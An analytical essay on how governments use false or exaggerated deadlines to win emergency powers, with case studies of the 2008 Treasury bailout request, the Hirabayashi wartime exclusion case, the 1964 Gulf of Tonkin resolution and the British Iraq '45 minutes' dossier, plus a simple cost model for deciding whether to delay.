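# Manufactured urgency: how false deadlines and ticking-bomb arguments win governments new powers

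## What it means to say there is no time

An urgency claim is a statement that a harm will come before ordinary procedure can deal with it, so officials must receive or use some power now. Ordinary procedure means the debate, evidence, consultation and review a decision normally gets. Governments make urgency claims in wars, financial panics and terror campaigns, and some are true. In manufactured urgency, the people making the claim understate how much time there is. They may invent a reason for haste, leave out doubts, or present accurate facts in a misleading way.

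On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Treasury asked Congress for immediate new powers. Its draft bill of about three pages, the *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008), would have let the Treasury Secretary buy mortgage-related assets on terms of his own choosing and hold up to $700 billion of them at any one time. Section 8 would have made those decisions "non-reviewable" by any court or agency. On 23 September the Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked senators to pass the bill "quickly and cleanly" (*Testimony by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. before the Senate Banking Committee*). Officials wanted a vote as early as Friday 26 September, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Congress Wary of Treasury Bailout Plan* (2008), but Congress took until 3 October.

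Paulson was asking for an emergency power, which lets officials bypass some part of ordinary procedure, usually on their own finding that a crisis exists. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, describes such powers as special authorities meant for extraordinary and unexpected crises, which American presidents too often try to turn into blank checks. The argument for emergency powers is that existing law may not fit an event nobody foresaw, and a legislature of two chambers cannot always change the law fast enough. The president therefore gets extra leeway until the emergency passes or Congress has time to act, as Goitein explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*.

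In the United States, a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 unlocks 137 statutory provisions, by Goitein's count. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* notes that the president need not meet any substantive test before making one. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Justice Robert Jackson suspected in 1952 that its framers had foreseen that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

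### The parts of the claim

Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, proposes that scholars study emergency claims in place of emergencies. Somebody tells an audience that a situation is an emergency, and the audience accepts, ignores or rejects the claim. To do that sensibly the audience has to take the claim apart. An urgency claim has five parts:

- the harm;
- the time to harm, or how long until it occurs if nobody does anything new;
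- the time that ordinary procedure would take;
- whether the power asked for would avert the harm;
- the cost of waiting, or the extra expected harm from delaying the decision for a stated period.

Each part can be false while the others are true. Real cases are less clear-cut, but in most, one part is more plainly false than the others.

Iraq's weapons are the obvious case of a false harm. In 2002 and 2003, the Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was close to acquiring a nuclear one. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) concludes that virtually none of the administration's claims held up. With student debt, the harm was real, and the weak part of the argument was the time to harm. When President Biden invoked a Covid-19 emergency power in 2022 to forgive part of the debt, it had burdened American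 borrowers for decades, and the pandemic was more than two years old.

Slow procedure could not justify President Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the southern border, because ordinary procedure had already finished. Congress had repeatedly refused the money he wanted for a border wall. Trump said of the declaration, "I didn't need to do this."

The 2008 bill shows how a claim can be right about the harm but wrong about the remedy. The Congressional Research Service, in *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)*, describes a crisis that reached "near-panic proportions" that September. Paulson told senators that buying troubled assets was the most effective step they could take. On 14 October, eleven days after the bill became law, the Treasury announced that its first programme would instead buy preferred shares in banks, leaving the bad assets on the banks' books. Purchases of mortgage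 securities came later and remained a small part of the total. Markets had worsened in the meantime and a purchase scheme had proved hard to build, so this looks like an honest change of mind. Still, legislators who hurried because of the remedy did so for a plan the Treasury then set aside.

Even when a harm is close and a legislature is slow, waiting may add little to it, because temporary measures contain the threat or officials can repair the damage later. By the time Paulson testified, the government had lent to the insurer AIG and guaranteed money market funds. He called the steps taken so far necessary but not sufficient, and nobody could have known how long they would hold.

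The benefits of the delay are easier to see. MPR News' *Sold to US taxpayers for $700B* (2008) described a three-page plan that had grown into a complex package with more congressional oversight and some protection for taxpayers. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), one of the overseers created by the final law, had reported in July 2009 that the Treasury seemed to be recovering only 66 percent of the estimated worth of its warrants, which are rights to buy bank shares. The Treasury changed its method, partly under pressure from the panel, and later sales brought in 103 cents on the dollar. The panel was judging its own work, but the change in prices is hard to dispute.

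### Gravity, necessity and threat inflation

A danger can be grave without being so urgent that there is no time to legislate. The Brennan Center calls climate change the greatest threat humans have ever faced, but argues against using emergency powers to address it. Climate change is not sudden, no temporary measure will fix it, and Congress has had years to consider it. One can dispute the Center's conclusion, since delay does make warming worse, and still accept that a problem requiring decades of legislation leaves time to legislate.

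A measure is necessary if the job cannot be done without it, even if there are years left to adopt it. In his testimony, for example, Paulson pressed for immediate asset purchases and also called for reform of an outdated regulatory structure, but he put off the debate over reform until the crisis had passed. Congress passed its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010.

Threat inflation means overstating how likely or how grave a danger is. It may or may not include overstating how soon the danger will come. Kaufmann separates it from ordinary caution by four signs, any one of which is enough:

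- claims beyond anything that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions about facts that have little to do with one another;
- a softer standard of proof for intelligence that points to danger;
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Hussein's intentions and the intentions from the weapons.

Kaufmann's leading example is the portrayal of Saddam Hussein as a madman who could not be deterred, at a time when an American intelligence estimate judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely. The portrayal exaggerated the likelihood of an attack but gave no date for one. Secretary of State Colin Powell added time pressure in February 2003 when he told the UN Security Council that leaving Hussein with weapons of mass destruction "for a few more months or years is not an ...". Lawyers and ethicists use a separate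 term, imminence, for the requirement that a threat be about to materialise before anyone uses force or exceptional power against it.

### How urgency claims go wrong

Officials can mislead without stating anything false. During the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, they cited intercepted North Vietnamese messages to Congress but withheld doubts about what those messages showed. A number can be misleading in a similar way. The "45 minutes" in the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq referred to how quickly weapons could be readied, but it was easy to mistake for a deadline.

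Sometimes the deadline is real, but the person invoking it created it. In 2025 President Trump took control of the police in Washington, DC, under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the limit approached, he threatened to declare a national emergency if Congress did not act, though his own order had started the 30 days. Goitein adds that none of the 137 emergency provisions gives a president any authority over the city's police. Paulson's Friday deadline is harder to classify. The prepared testimony named no event due that day, and bank panics don't follow a schedule. But once a Treasury Secretary has said in public that credit will freeze without a new law, refusing the law becomes more dangerous, so making the claim can make it partly true, even when the speaker is sincere.

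Many false alarms are mistakes rather than manufactured urgency. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* observes that the academic literature on misjudged threats deals mostly with errors of perception, such as psychological bias and bad intelligence, and treats dishonesty as a separate source of exaggeration. Haste is one cause of error. *The Damocles Delusion* relies mainly on surveys about national power, but it includes a supplementary experiment in which people perceived more threat when time pressure pushed them towards intuitive judgment. This was a single experiment, and its subjects were not making decisions for a government. If the effect also holds for officials, one who hears that only hours remain will tend to see a larger danger and may pass on an inflated warning in good faith.

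### Telling invention from error

Outright invention is the hardest form to prove. The best-documented case comes from the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942. A jury convicted Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, of defying the army's curfew and exclusion orders. The government argued before the Supreme Court in 1943 that nobody could readily pick out the disloyal, so the army had needed to restrain the whole group "at once". The Solicitor General added that the urgency had ruled out individual loyalty hearings.

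Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who had issued the orders, gave a different reason in a report printed that April. He wrote that it was "not that there was insufficient time". He believed that no amount of time would have made it possible to tell the loyal from the disloyal. The Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942* explains that the passage troubled Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy because the War Department had been claiming that there was no time for hearings.

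In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington traced what followed through the army's own messages. McCloy sent word that he would not object to a statement that time was of the essence. DeWitt at first refused to change a word, but then relented. The revised report replaced the sentence about time with "Their loyalties were unknown, and time was of the essence." A message of 9 May 1943 ordered staff to recall the copies sent to Washington and to have the records of their receipt destroyed.

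The Justice Department's lawyers did not know the original existed. In June the Supreme Court upheld the curfew conviction, and Justice Douglas wrote that group treatment might be the only practicable course "where the peril is great and the time is short". The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a surviving copy of the original in 1982. In 1987 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Hirabayashi v. US* that both of Hirabayashi's convictions should be vacated.

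The same argument about time was honest or dishonest depending on who made it. The Justice Department's lawyers repeated what the army had told them. DeWitt's belief was false and racist ("There isn't such a thing as a loyal Japanese", the general said on the telephone in January 1943), but the first report stated it openly. The dishonest people were the officials who had read his stated reason, replaced it with a more respectable one and tried to erase the record of the change.

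The most useful evidence is the history of the drafts, compared with what each speaker knew at the time. Destroyed records count heavily, and so does the direction of the mistakes. Honest analysts err both ways, while selective use of evidence would produce Kaufmann's second sign, worst cases on every unrelated question. Conduct also matters, since people who believe in a deadline usually act as if it binds them. The exclusion order for Hirabayashi's part of Seattle came on 10 May 1942, five months after Pearl Harbor. That delay is weaker evidence, because moving more than 100,000 people takes time whatever the motive. The threatened harm was also doubtful. A federal commission's report, which the National Park Service publishes, records the government's concession that it had no evidence of sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast in February 1942.

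### A rule for deciding whether to wait

Herzig-Yoshinaga's discovery came 39 years too late for the judges of 1943. People who face a claim of urgency have to decide before any such drafts turn up. In a *Boston Review* interview with Johnson, the scholar Elaine Scarry called it spurious to say that fast action leaves no time for ordinary deliberation, and argued that thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible". That argument is strongest where people have prepared. One of Scarry's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Rubenstein considers the procedure Scarry describes to be nearly all habit and reflex. Where nobody has prepared, checking takes time, and somebody must judge whether it is worth the delay.

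A simple calculation helps. Suppose a legislature can grant a power today or spend a week checking the claim first. Let *q* be the chance that the claim is true, and *C* the cost of granting the power by mistake. Checking would expose a share *r* of false claims. Waiting a week therefore saves, on average, (1 − *q*) × *r* × *C*. If the claim is true, however, the week adds *d* to the chance of a disaster that would cost *L*, so waiting also costs *q* × *d* × *L* on average. Waiting is better when

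(1 − *q*) × *r* × *C* > *q* × *d* × *L*

In an example with illustrative numbers, a claim has probability *q* = 0.7 of being true, and a check catches two in three false claims. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and mistakenly granting broad power would do 50.

| Power asked for | *C* | *d* | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 50 | 0.01 | 10 | 7 | Wait |
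| Broad | 50 | 0.02 | 10 | 14 | Act |
| Narrow | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 7 | Act at once |

Only *d* changes between the first row and the second, from one chance in a hundred to one in fifty. That is enough to reverse the answer, since the threshold is about 1.4 percent, but no legislator could tell the two figures apart on the basis of a closed briefing. An official who wants the power can therefore describe the harm truthfully, admit some uncertainty, and still win by overstating *d*, the quantity outsiders are least able to check.

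Officials can influence *r* in the same way. President Bush said in September 2002 that the world might not be completely certain Iraq had a nuclear weapon until Hussein used one. If that were so, no inspection could expose a false claim, *r* would be zero, and waiting would have no value however small the danger. Officials who withhold their doubts also lower *r*, because the people checking the claim have less to find.

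Asking for less power lowers the proof of urgency required, as the third row shows. With *d* at 0.01, the broad power is worth granting at once only if the claim is at least 77 percent likely to be true, but 25 percent is enough for the narrow power. Scope, duration and review all affect *C*. In the Treasury's 2008 draft, the ban on court review raised *C* and the two-year limit on new purchases lowered it. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, also lowers *C*. An official who truly fears the deadline has good reason to offer such limits in exchange for speed. If an official refuses them all, legislators have some evidence, though not proof, that the official cares more about the power than the deadline.

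The rule has a serious limit in that nobody knows *q* or *d* in a real crisis, and the best-informed estimates usually come from the people asking for the power. It is most useful for working out how large *d* would have to be before haste made sense, and then asking whether anyone has given a reason to believe *d* is that large. The rule also omits two effects of delay. Checkers can wrongly reject a true claim, which makes waiting more harmful than the rule implies, and delay can improve a power that really is needed, as it did in 2008.

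The comparison is even less reliable when losses are irreversible. If *L* stands for a destroyed city, a tiny *d* is enough to outweigh almost any *C*. With *L* at 100,000, a *d* of two in ten thousand has the same weight as the second row of the table. Whoever described the worst catastrophe would win every argument if *C* were always reversible, but *C* can be irreversible too. Hirabayashi was 24 when he refused to report, and the Ninth Circuit did not clear his name until he was a professor emeritus.

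## Doubts withheld from Congress in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis

Mistakenly authorizing a war is also irreversible for the people who die in it. In August 1964 the US Congress gave President Lyndon Johnson open-ended authority to use force in Southeast Asia, two days after he asked for it. He based his request on two reported attacks by North Vietnamese boats on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Only the first attack happened. Officials presented the second to Congress as fact, although they knew that the commander at the scene had expressed doubts about it.

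### The draft resolution of June 1964

The administration had considered asking for such authority before there was any attack to cite. On 10 June McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether to seek a resolution letting the president take whatever action he judged necessary to defend the region. Wright and Kraemer (1968) quote it at length in *Presidential Decisions The Gulf of Tonkin Attacks of August 1964*, a draft government history. Bundy expected Congress to ask "what change in the situation requires such a resolution now?" He thought that without an "acute emergency" the administration could get a resolution only within the next three weeks.

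Bundy also saw little harm in going without a resolution. He thought Johnson would still have enough freedom to act, short of direct American attacks on North Vietnam. If the situation changed drastically, Congress could meet in emergency session in November, or conceivably in September. Bundy's brother William, an assistant secretary of state, had already drafted possible texts. Johnson put the resolution aside because he feared for his image of moderation before the November election, according to *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. Its author, Robert Hanyok, was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

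The June texts show that officials did not design the authority in response to the events of August. They don't show that anyone planned to fake an attack, since governments routinely draft documents for contingencies. Bundy's memorandum also shows that Johnson's own adviser thought the request could wait for months.

### The attack of 2 August

Two secret American programmes overlapped in the Gulf that summer. Under the first, OPLAN 34A, commandos raided the North Vietnamese coast. Prados (2004) explains in *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* that most of the crews were South Vietnamese, but the United States controlled the missions, the US Navy had bought the boats, and the CIA had picked the targets. Under the second, Desoto, American destroyers sailed along the coast and recorded radar and radio signals. Washington saw the two as separate operations, but the North Vietnamese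 had no reason to do so.

Commandos shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu on the night of 30–31 July. The destroyer USS *Maddox* was patrolling near Hon Me by the morning of 1 August. On 2 August, the NSA warned several commands, but not the *Maddox*, that the raids might make North Vietnam react more severely to the patrol.

That afternoon three torpedo boats closed on the ship. The *Maddox* fired first, with three warning shots that the administration never reported. The boats' torpedoes missed, and jets from an American carrier then damaged all three boats. One bullet hit the *Maddox*, and four sailors died on one of the boats. Intercepted orders suggested confusion among the North Vietnamese, since naval headquarters in Haiphong had told the boats not to fight by day.

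Johnson did not retaliate. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later testified that the attack might have been a local commander's impulse, but on 3 August he had told Johnson by telephone that there was "no question" the island raids had a bearing on it. Johnson sent a second destroyer, the USS *Turner Joy*, and warned North Vietnam of "grave consequences" if it attacked again. Commandos raided the coast again that night. Because Johnson had not retaliated for the real attack, the case for striking back now depended entirely on whether there was another.

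### 4 August by the clock

On the night of 4 August, in rough weather, the two destroyers picked up radar contacts that appeared and vanished on all sides. They fired more than 370 shells and dodged more than twenty supposed torpedoes. Commander James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew low over the ships for more than ninety minutes, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower". Washington was about half a day behind the Gulf, so officials there followed the battle on Tuesday morning. The times below are Washington times, mostly from a Pentagon chronology that Wright and Kraemer used.

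| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:13 a.m. | The NSA warns the Pentagon of "imminent plans" for North Vietnamese naval action, possibly against the patrol |
| 9:12 a.m. | McNamara passes the warning to Johnson |
| 9:25 a.m. | McNamara and the military chiefs' representatives start discussing how to retaliate |
| About 10:00 a.m. | The destroyers report that they are under attack |
| About 1:00 p.m. | Johnson sits down to lunch with his advisers, and over two hours they settle on air strikes |
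| 1:27 p.m. | A cable arrives from Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, doubting many of the reports |
| 4:08 p.m. | McNamara questions Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander, about the doubts |
| 4:47 p.m. | McNamara and the Joint Chiefs meet and conclude that an attack occurred |
| 6:45 p.m. | Johnson briefs sixteen congressional leaders |
| 10:43 p.m. | The first strike aircraft take off |
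| 11:36 p.m. | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

In a cable at 1:27 p.m., Herrick attributed many of the contacts and torpedo reports to "freak weather effects" and "overeager sonarmen". He wrote that nobody on the *Maddox* had seen an enemy boat, and suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action". About an hour later he was less sceptical. In a cable reproduced by the U.S. Naval Institute, he was certain that the original ambush was "bonafide" but found the rest confusing. At 4:08, Sharp told McNamara that there was a "slight possibility" of no attack at all, and recommended holding the strike until they had "a definite indication of what happened".

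Herrick had also proposed a thorough air search for wreckage in the morning, which would have delayed the strikes by less than a day. Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another retaliatory strike, but this time they ordered a search of the area first. The searchers found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate.

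Hanyok finds it "not totally clear" why Johnson moved so fast in August. One likely reason is the election, in which his opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, could have called any hesitation weakness. Television added to the pressure. Officials spent much of the afternoon and evening coordinating the launch with the president's broadcast, which was planned for 9 p.m. but postponed because the carriers weren't ready.

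### How analysts misread the intercepts

With the sightings in doubt, the case rested on two intercepted messages. The first was the supposed order to attack. On 4 August a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, picked up an instruction to three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for military operations that night. The operators caught only the first part, which named no target. The Marines inferred that the destroyers were the target and sent an urgent alert.

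The Vietnamese phrase that analysts at Phu Bai read as "military operations" can also mean a long movement or voyage. A navy post in the Philippines took the same message to be about refuelling a boat damaged on 2 August, but it gave its report a low priority, so the report came out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. The Phu Bai analysts corrected their alert sooner. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, they reported that the only torpedo boat named in the alert was about to be towed home.

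The second message looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. In the NSA's translation, the sender claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". When McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met at 4:47, they relied on five pieces of evidence, two of which came from this message. A third was the opinion of Sharp, who told the Pentagon at 5:23 that the intercept "pins it down better than anything so far".

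The message's timing did not fit a report on that night's fighting. The North Vietnamese logged it about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and nearly an hour before they stopped. Someone first had to write it, encrypt it and pass it through headquarters, so the original report dates from around the first shots or earlier.

The contents were also wrong. The Philippines post had translated the loss as "two comrades", not two ships. Dead sailors and gunfire at American planes both fit the events of 2 August, and no boat fired at a plane on 4 August. Hanyok also found that the NSA had combined two separate messages. He thinks the second half, about aircraft falling into the sea, described flares and star shells that watchers on the coast saw that night. Prados dates that part to 2 August as well. On either reading, the document is not evidence of a second attack.

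American listeners had heard the attackers' orders, tracking reports and talk between boats on 2 August, but they heard no such communications on 4 August, when North Vietnam's last accurate fix on the destroyers was almost five hours old. A North Vietnamese summary of the week's combat, which the Americans intercepted on 6 August, covered the fighting on the 2nd and the 5th but mentioned none on the 4th.

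### Which reports the NSA left out

This began as an understandable error. Probably fewer than ten people staffed the NSA's crisis desk, in shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists were barely out of language school. They were unsure whether the second message referred to that night's events, and decided by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss".

The reports that followed are harder to excuse. In October 1964 Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang, a staff officer at the agency, compiled its official chronology of the crisis. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports that bore on the supposed attack, but Lang's chronology included only the six that could suggest aggressive intent. It left out the reports about salvaging the damaged boats and the messages telling North Vietnamese vessels to stay away from the Americans. Summaries issued in the first days had already used fragments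 out of context. One said two bombers were shadowing the destroyers, when a merchant ship had reported two propeller planes that were probably American.

Hanyok concludes that people at the agency made "an active effort to make SIGINT [signals intelligence] fit the claim". He could not establish why. He found no order or memorandum explaining the selection, and the staff he cites insisted that they had not bent to the White House. Fatigue can't explain choices that people were still making in October. He settles on the explanation that they believed the attack had happened and rationalised away whatever contradicted it. The original Vietnamese text of the crucial message is missing from the files, which leaves room for suspicion. The U.S. Naval Institute article credits Hanyok with finding that some intercepts were falsified, but he wrote that the mishandling involved no manufactured evidence.

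These findings took decades to become public. Hanyok published them in a classified journal in 2001, and the NSA did not release the article until 2005. Senior NSA officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005).

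### Two days in Congress

By the time Johnson's request reached Congress on 5 August, the retaliation was over. American planes had flown 64 sorties against four naval bases and an oil depot. Johnson had ordered them as commander in chief and maintained that the responsibility for retaliating was his alone. On the evening of 4 August, he had told congressional leaders, "I don't think any resolution is necessary", though he thought it would be better to have one because of what had happened in Korea. President Truman had gone to war there without a vote in Congress, and many members had turned on him when the fighting went badly.

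Congress never voted on whether to hit back at once, the decision that was arguably urgent. Members voted instead on a resolution that approved "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. It also declared the United States ready to use armed force, "as the President determines", to help any country covered by a regional defence treaty. The resolution had no end date, and neither did the authorisation for force that Congress passed in September 2001.

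In a message that the House Foreign Affairs Committee reprinted in *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia*, Johnson asked for prompt passage of the resolution to convince "the aggressive Communist nations" that American policy would continue through three months of election campaigning. A show of unity loses force if it comes late, but Congress could have endorsed the strikes that week and debated the wider authority afterwards. Nothing that happened next suggests that a few weeks' delay would have mattered. Johnson did not begin sustained bombing of the North or send combat troops to the South until early 1965, about six months later.

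The House acted faster than the Senate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* states that the House held no hearings, but Wright and Kraemer record one closed session on 6 August, when the Foreign Affairs Committee heard McNamara, the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee approved the resolution 29 to 0. The full House discussed it for forty minutes and passed it 416 to 0 on 7 August (Voteview, *88th Congress > House > Vote 197*).

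Two Senate committees held a joint closed hearing that lasted just over an hour and a half. Senator Russell Long told the witnesses that "the quicker you shoot back the better off you are". Accounts differ on how long the full Senate then debated. The Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) describes an agreement to limit debate to three hours over 6 and 7 August, but the Council on Foreign Relations gives the actual length as eight hours and forty minutes, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette as nine hours. The longer figures are probably right for the whole debate, and the three-hour limit may have applied only to the last morning, before a vote set for 1 p.m.

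In 1957, the Senate had spent 13 days on a similar request from President Eisenhower for authority to use force in the Middle East. Staff who remembered that debate could hardly believe how quickly the Senate handled the Tonkin resolution. Few senators attended the debate, and the resolution passed 88 to 2.

J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and was an old friend of Johnson's, managed the resolution on the floor. Senator Gaylord Nelson offered an amendment stating that American involvement should stay limited. *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege*, a newspaper report of the time, says Fulbright called the amendment "unobjectionable" and an accurate reflection of the president's policy as he understood it. He still refused it, because the House had already voted and the two chambers would have needed time to agree on a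 common text. Senators gave up a written statement of limits to avoid a short delay, even though the strikes they were endorsing had ended two days earlier.

### Whether Johnson and McNamara lied

McNamara lied about the raids. After a tip from a Pentagon officer, Senator Wayne Morse asked at the joint hearing whether covert operations might have provoked the North Vietnamese. McNamara replied that the navy had "played absolutely no part in" any South Vietnamese operations and had not known of them, if they had happened at all. A small part of this is defensible, since the *Maddox* apparently did not know about specific missions. But three days earlier McNamara had described the island raids to Johnson in detail, down to the thousand or so rounds of ammunition, and he knew who backed them and what they had probably provoked.

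McNamara probably believed on 4 August that the second attack had happened. He had questioned Sharp about the doubts, and the answer he got relied on an intercept whose defects the NSA had not pointed out to him. The National Security Archive also describes senior officials as unaware of the gaps in the intelligence. McNamara still found the evidence for an attack convincing in his memoirs three decades later.

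McNamara and Johnson could have believed in the attack and still told Congress about the doubts. At 6:45 that evening, Johnson told the congressional leaders that "nine torpedoes were shot at our destroyers". He had decided on the strikes while a cable casting doubt on the torpedo reports was on its way up the chain of command. In a final report, sent less than an hour before the meeting, the patrol attributed every torpedo contact except possibly the first to the noise of its own propellers. That report may not have reached the White House in time, but the earlier cable and Sharp's advice had certainly reached McNamara, who attended the meeting. The Senate Historical Office confirms that the administration did not share the doubts with Congress.

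McNamara kept looking for proof while Congress deliberated. Late on 6 August, the day McNamara testified, a defence intelligence officer told the NSA that the secretary found its latest summary "insufficient for his purposes". The agency asked its listening posts for anything more. Within five hours, early on 7 August in Washington, the intercept unit on the *Maddox* replied that it had nothing to prove an attack. Both chambers voted later that day. It isn't clear whether McNamara saw the reply before the votes, but he let them go ahead on evidence he considered insufficient.

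Johnson seems not to have wanted to hear doubts about the second attack. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that the president "did not like to deal with uncertainties", and that officials who doubted the reports kept quiet. By Johnson's own account, his experts told him that the "two comrades" might mean two boats or two men. A few days after the crisis he remarked that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish". The historian H. R. McMaster, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article, accuses Johnson and McNamara of outright deception. The evidence supports that charge on the raids. On the second attack, it better supports the view that they sincerely believed it had happened, then chose not to mention or pursue the reasons for doubt. Leaving out those doubts is enough to make this a case of manufactured urgency.

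### What Congress knew it was authorising

The Senate debate contradicts Fulbright's later argument that Congress had been deceived about the resolution itself. He wrote in 1979 that it was the only time Congress had "authorized war without knowing that it was doing so". During the debate, Senator John Sherman Cooper asked whether, if the president decided to use "such force as could lead into war", the resolution would give him that authority. Fulbright answered, "That is the way I would interpret it." Morse called the measure "a predated declaration of war". Ernest Gruening, the other senator to vote no, warned in the Congressional Record's *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964* (1964) that it authorised "escalation unlimited".

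Senators therefore knew how much power they were granting, but they lacked an honest account of the facts. They trusted Johnson not to use the power to its limit, and Fulbright assured them that the policy of not expanding the war "still holds". Scholars have several explanations for why many senators accepted this without examining it. Senator Maurine Neuberger said that in foreign policy "I did whatever Bill Fulbright said I should do."

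Congress bears some of the blame, though less than the Cooper exchange alone suggests. Morse asked the right question, and McNamara answered it falsely. A longer debate would have helped only if somebody had used the time to obtain Herrick's cables or the navy's competing translation, and on 6 August nobody outside the executive branch knew to ask for them.

### The 1968 hearings and the repeal

Fulbright's committee reopened the matter in February 1968, when more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam. McNamara told the senators that intelligence from a "highly classified and unimpeachable source" had confirmed the second attack, but he refused to leave copies of the intercepts with the committee. The senators saw only what was in the NSA's chronology, so they were checking the administration's claim against the six reports chosen to support it. Many stayed sceptical anyway,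 having learned by then of Herrick's cable and of the resolution drafted before the attacks. Fulbright spoke of his "very deep moral responsibility" for misleading the Senate.

Two of Senator J. William Fulbright's staff did not see the intercepts until the Nixon administration. Only one of the messages they were shown was from 4 August, and one of the two, J. Norvill Jones, thought it was a boastful account of the fight on 2 August. The NSA could not produce the original.

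Congress repealed the 1964 resolution in January 1971, but by then the war no longer depended on it. President Nixon insisted that he had other legal authority for the war, Congress kept funding it, and American combat troops stayed for two more years. To end the war, Congress would have had to refuse money for soldiers already in the field, which it was unwilling to do.

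## A readiness time mistaken for a deadline in the Iraq "45 minutes" claim

The British government made its best-known claim about Iraqi weapons on 24 September 2002, in a dossier titled *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The dossier stated that some of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were "deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them". The House of Commons approved the invasion almost six months later, on 18 March 2003, whereas Congress took two days over the Tonkin resolution.

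The figure was an estimate of how long Iraqi troops would need to get weapons ready after being ordered to fire. It did not indicate when such an order would come, or whether it ever would. Several newspapers still reported that British bases were less than an hour from attack.

### From an Iraqi officer to the Joint Intelligence Committee

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) received the report on 29 August 2002 from an established source, who passed on what a senior Iraqi officer had said. According to the officer, moving chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack took 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. The report did not identify the munitions or where they would come from.

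The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), in which the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials agree assessments for ministers, was then preparing a classified paper on how Iraq might use such weapons. In a draft of 5 September, its staff wrote that the munitions would come "from forward-deployed storage sites". To make the text more accurate, they cut those words from the final assessment of 9 September because the original report did not contain them. They still believed the words were true, and the cut removed the best sign that 45 minutes was the time needed to move munitions a short distance on a battlefield.

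### How the wording hardened

The judge Lord Hutton (2004) prints the successive versions in *The issues which arise*, a chapter of his report on the death of the government weapons expert David Kelly.

| September 2002 | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Draft JIC assessment | Munitions "from forward-deployed storage sites" could be ready "within 45 minutes" |
| 9th | Final JIC assessment | Munitions could be with military units and "ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" |
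| 10th–11th | Draft dossier, summary | Iraq "could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes of the order" |
| 16th | Draft dossier, main text | The Iraqi military "may be able to deploy" them within 45 minutes |
| 19th | Draft dossier, main text | The Iraqi military "are able to deploy" them within 45 minutes |
| 24th | Published summary | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes" |
| 24th | Blair's foreword | Military planning allows "some of the WMD to be ready within 45 minutes" |

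Dropping the 20 made the claim slightly less alarming, if anything, but the other changes made it more alarming. Munitions in the hands of military units became "WMD", a term that also covers nuclear bombs. In one place the main text still attributed the claim to what "intelligence indicates", but the summary presented it as a judgement, and Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreword as something the document "discloses".

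The change from "may" to "are" caused the most argument. On 17 September Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, told the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, that "may" was weaker than the wording in the summary. Scarlett replied the next day that the language "has been tightened". He later testified that his staff had noticed the mismatch before Campbell's note arrived, and that the original report contained no "may".

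If so, Campbell did not cause the change, but it was still a poor one. An informant's certainty is a weak reason for analysts to drop their own caution, especially when they don't know which weapons the informant means. The drafters could also have removed the mismatch by softening the summary.

The dossier left out other warnings too. According to Salon (2004), one was the JIC's statement on 9 September that production of the nerve agents sarin and VX would be "heavily dependent on hidden stocks of precursors". Leaving it out hid the JIC's uncertainty about whether Iraq could make the weapons that the dossier said it could fire so quickly.

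### The defence analysts' objection to "we judge"

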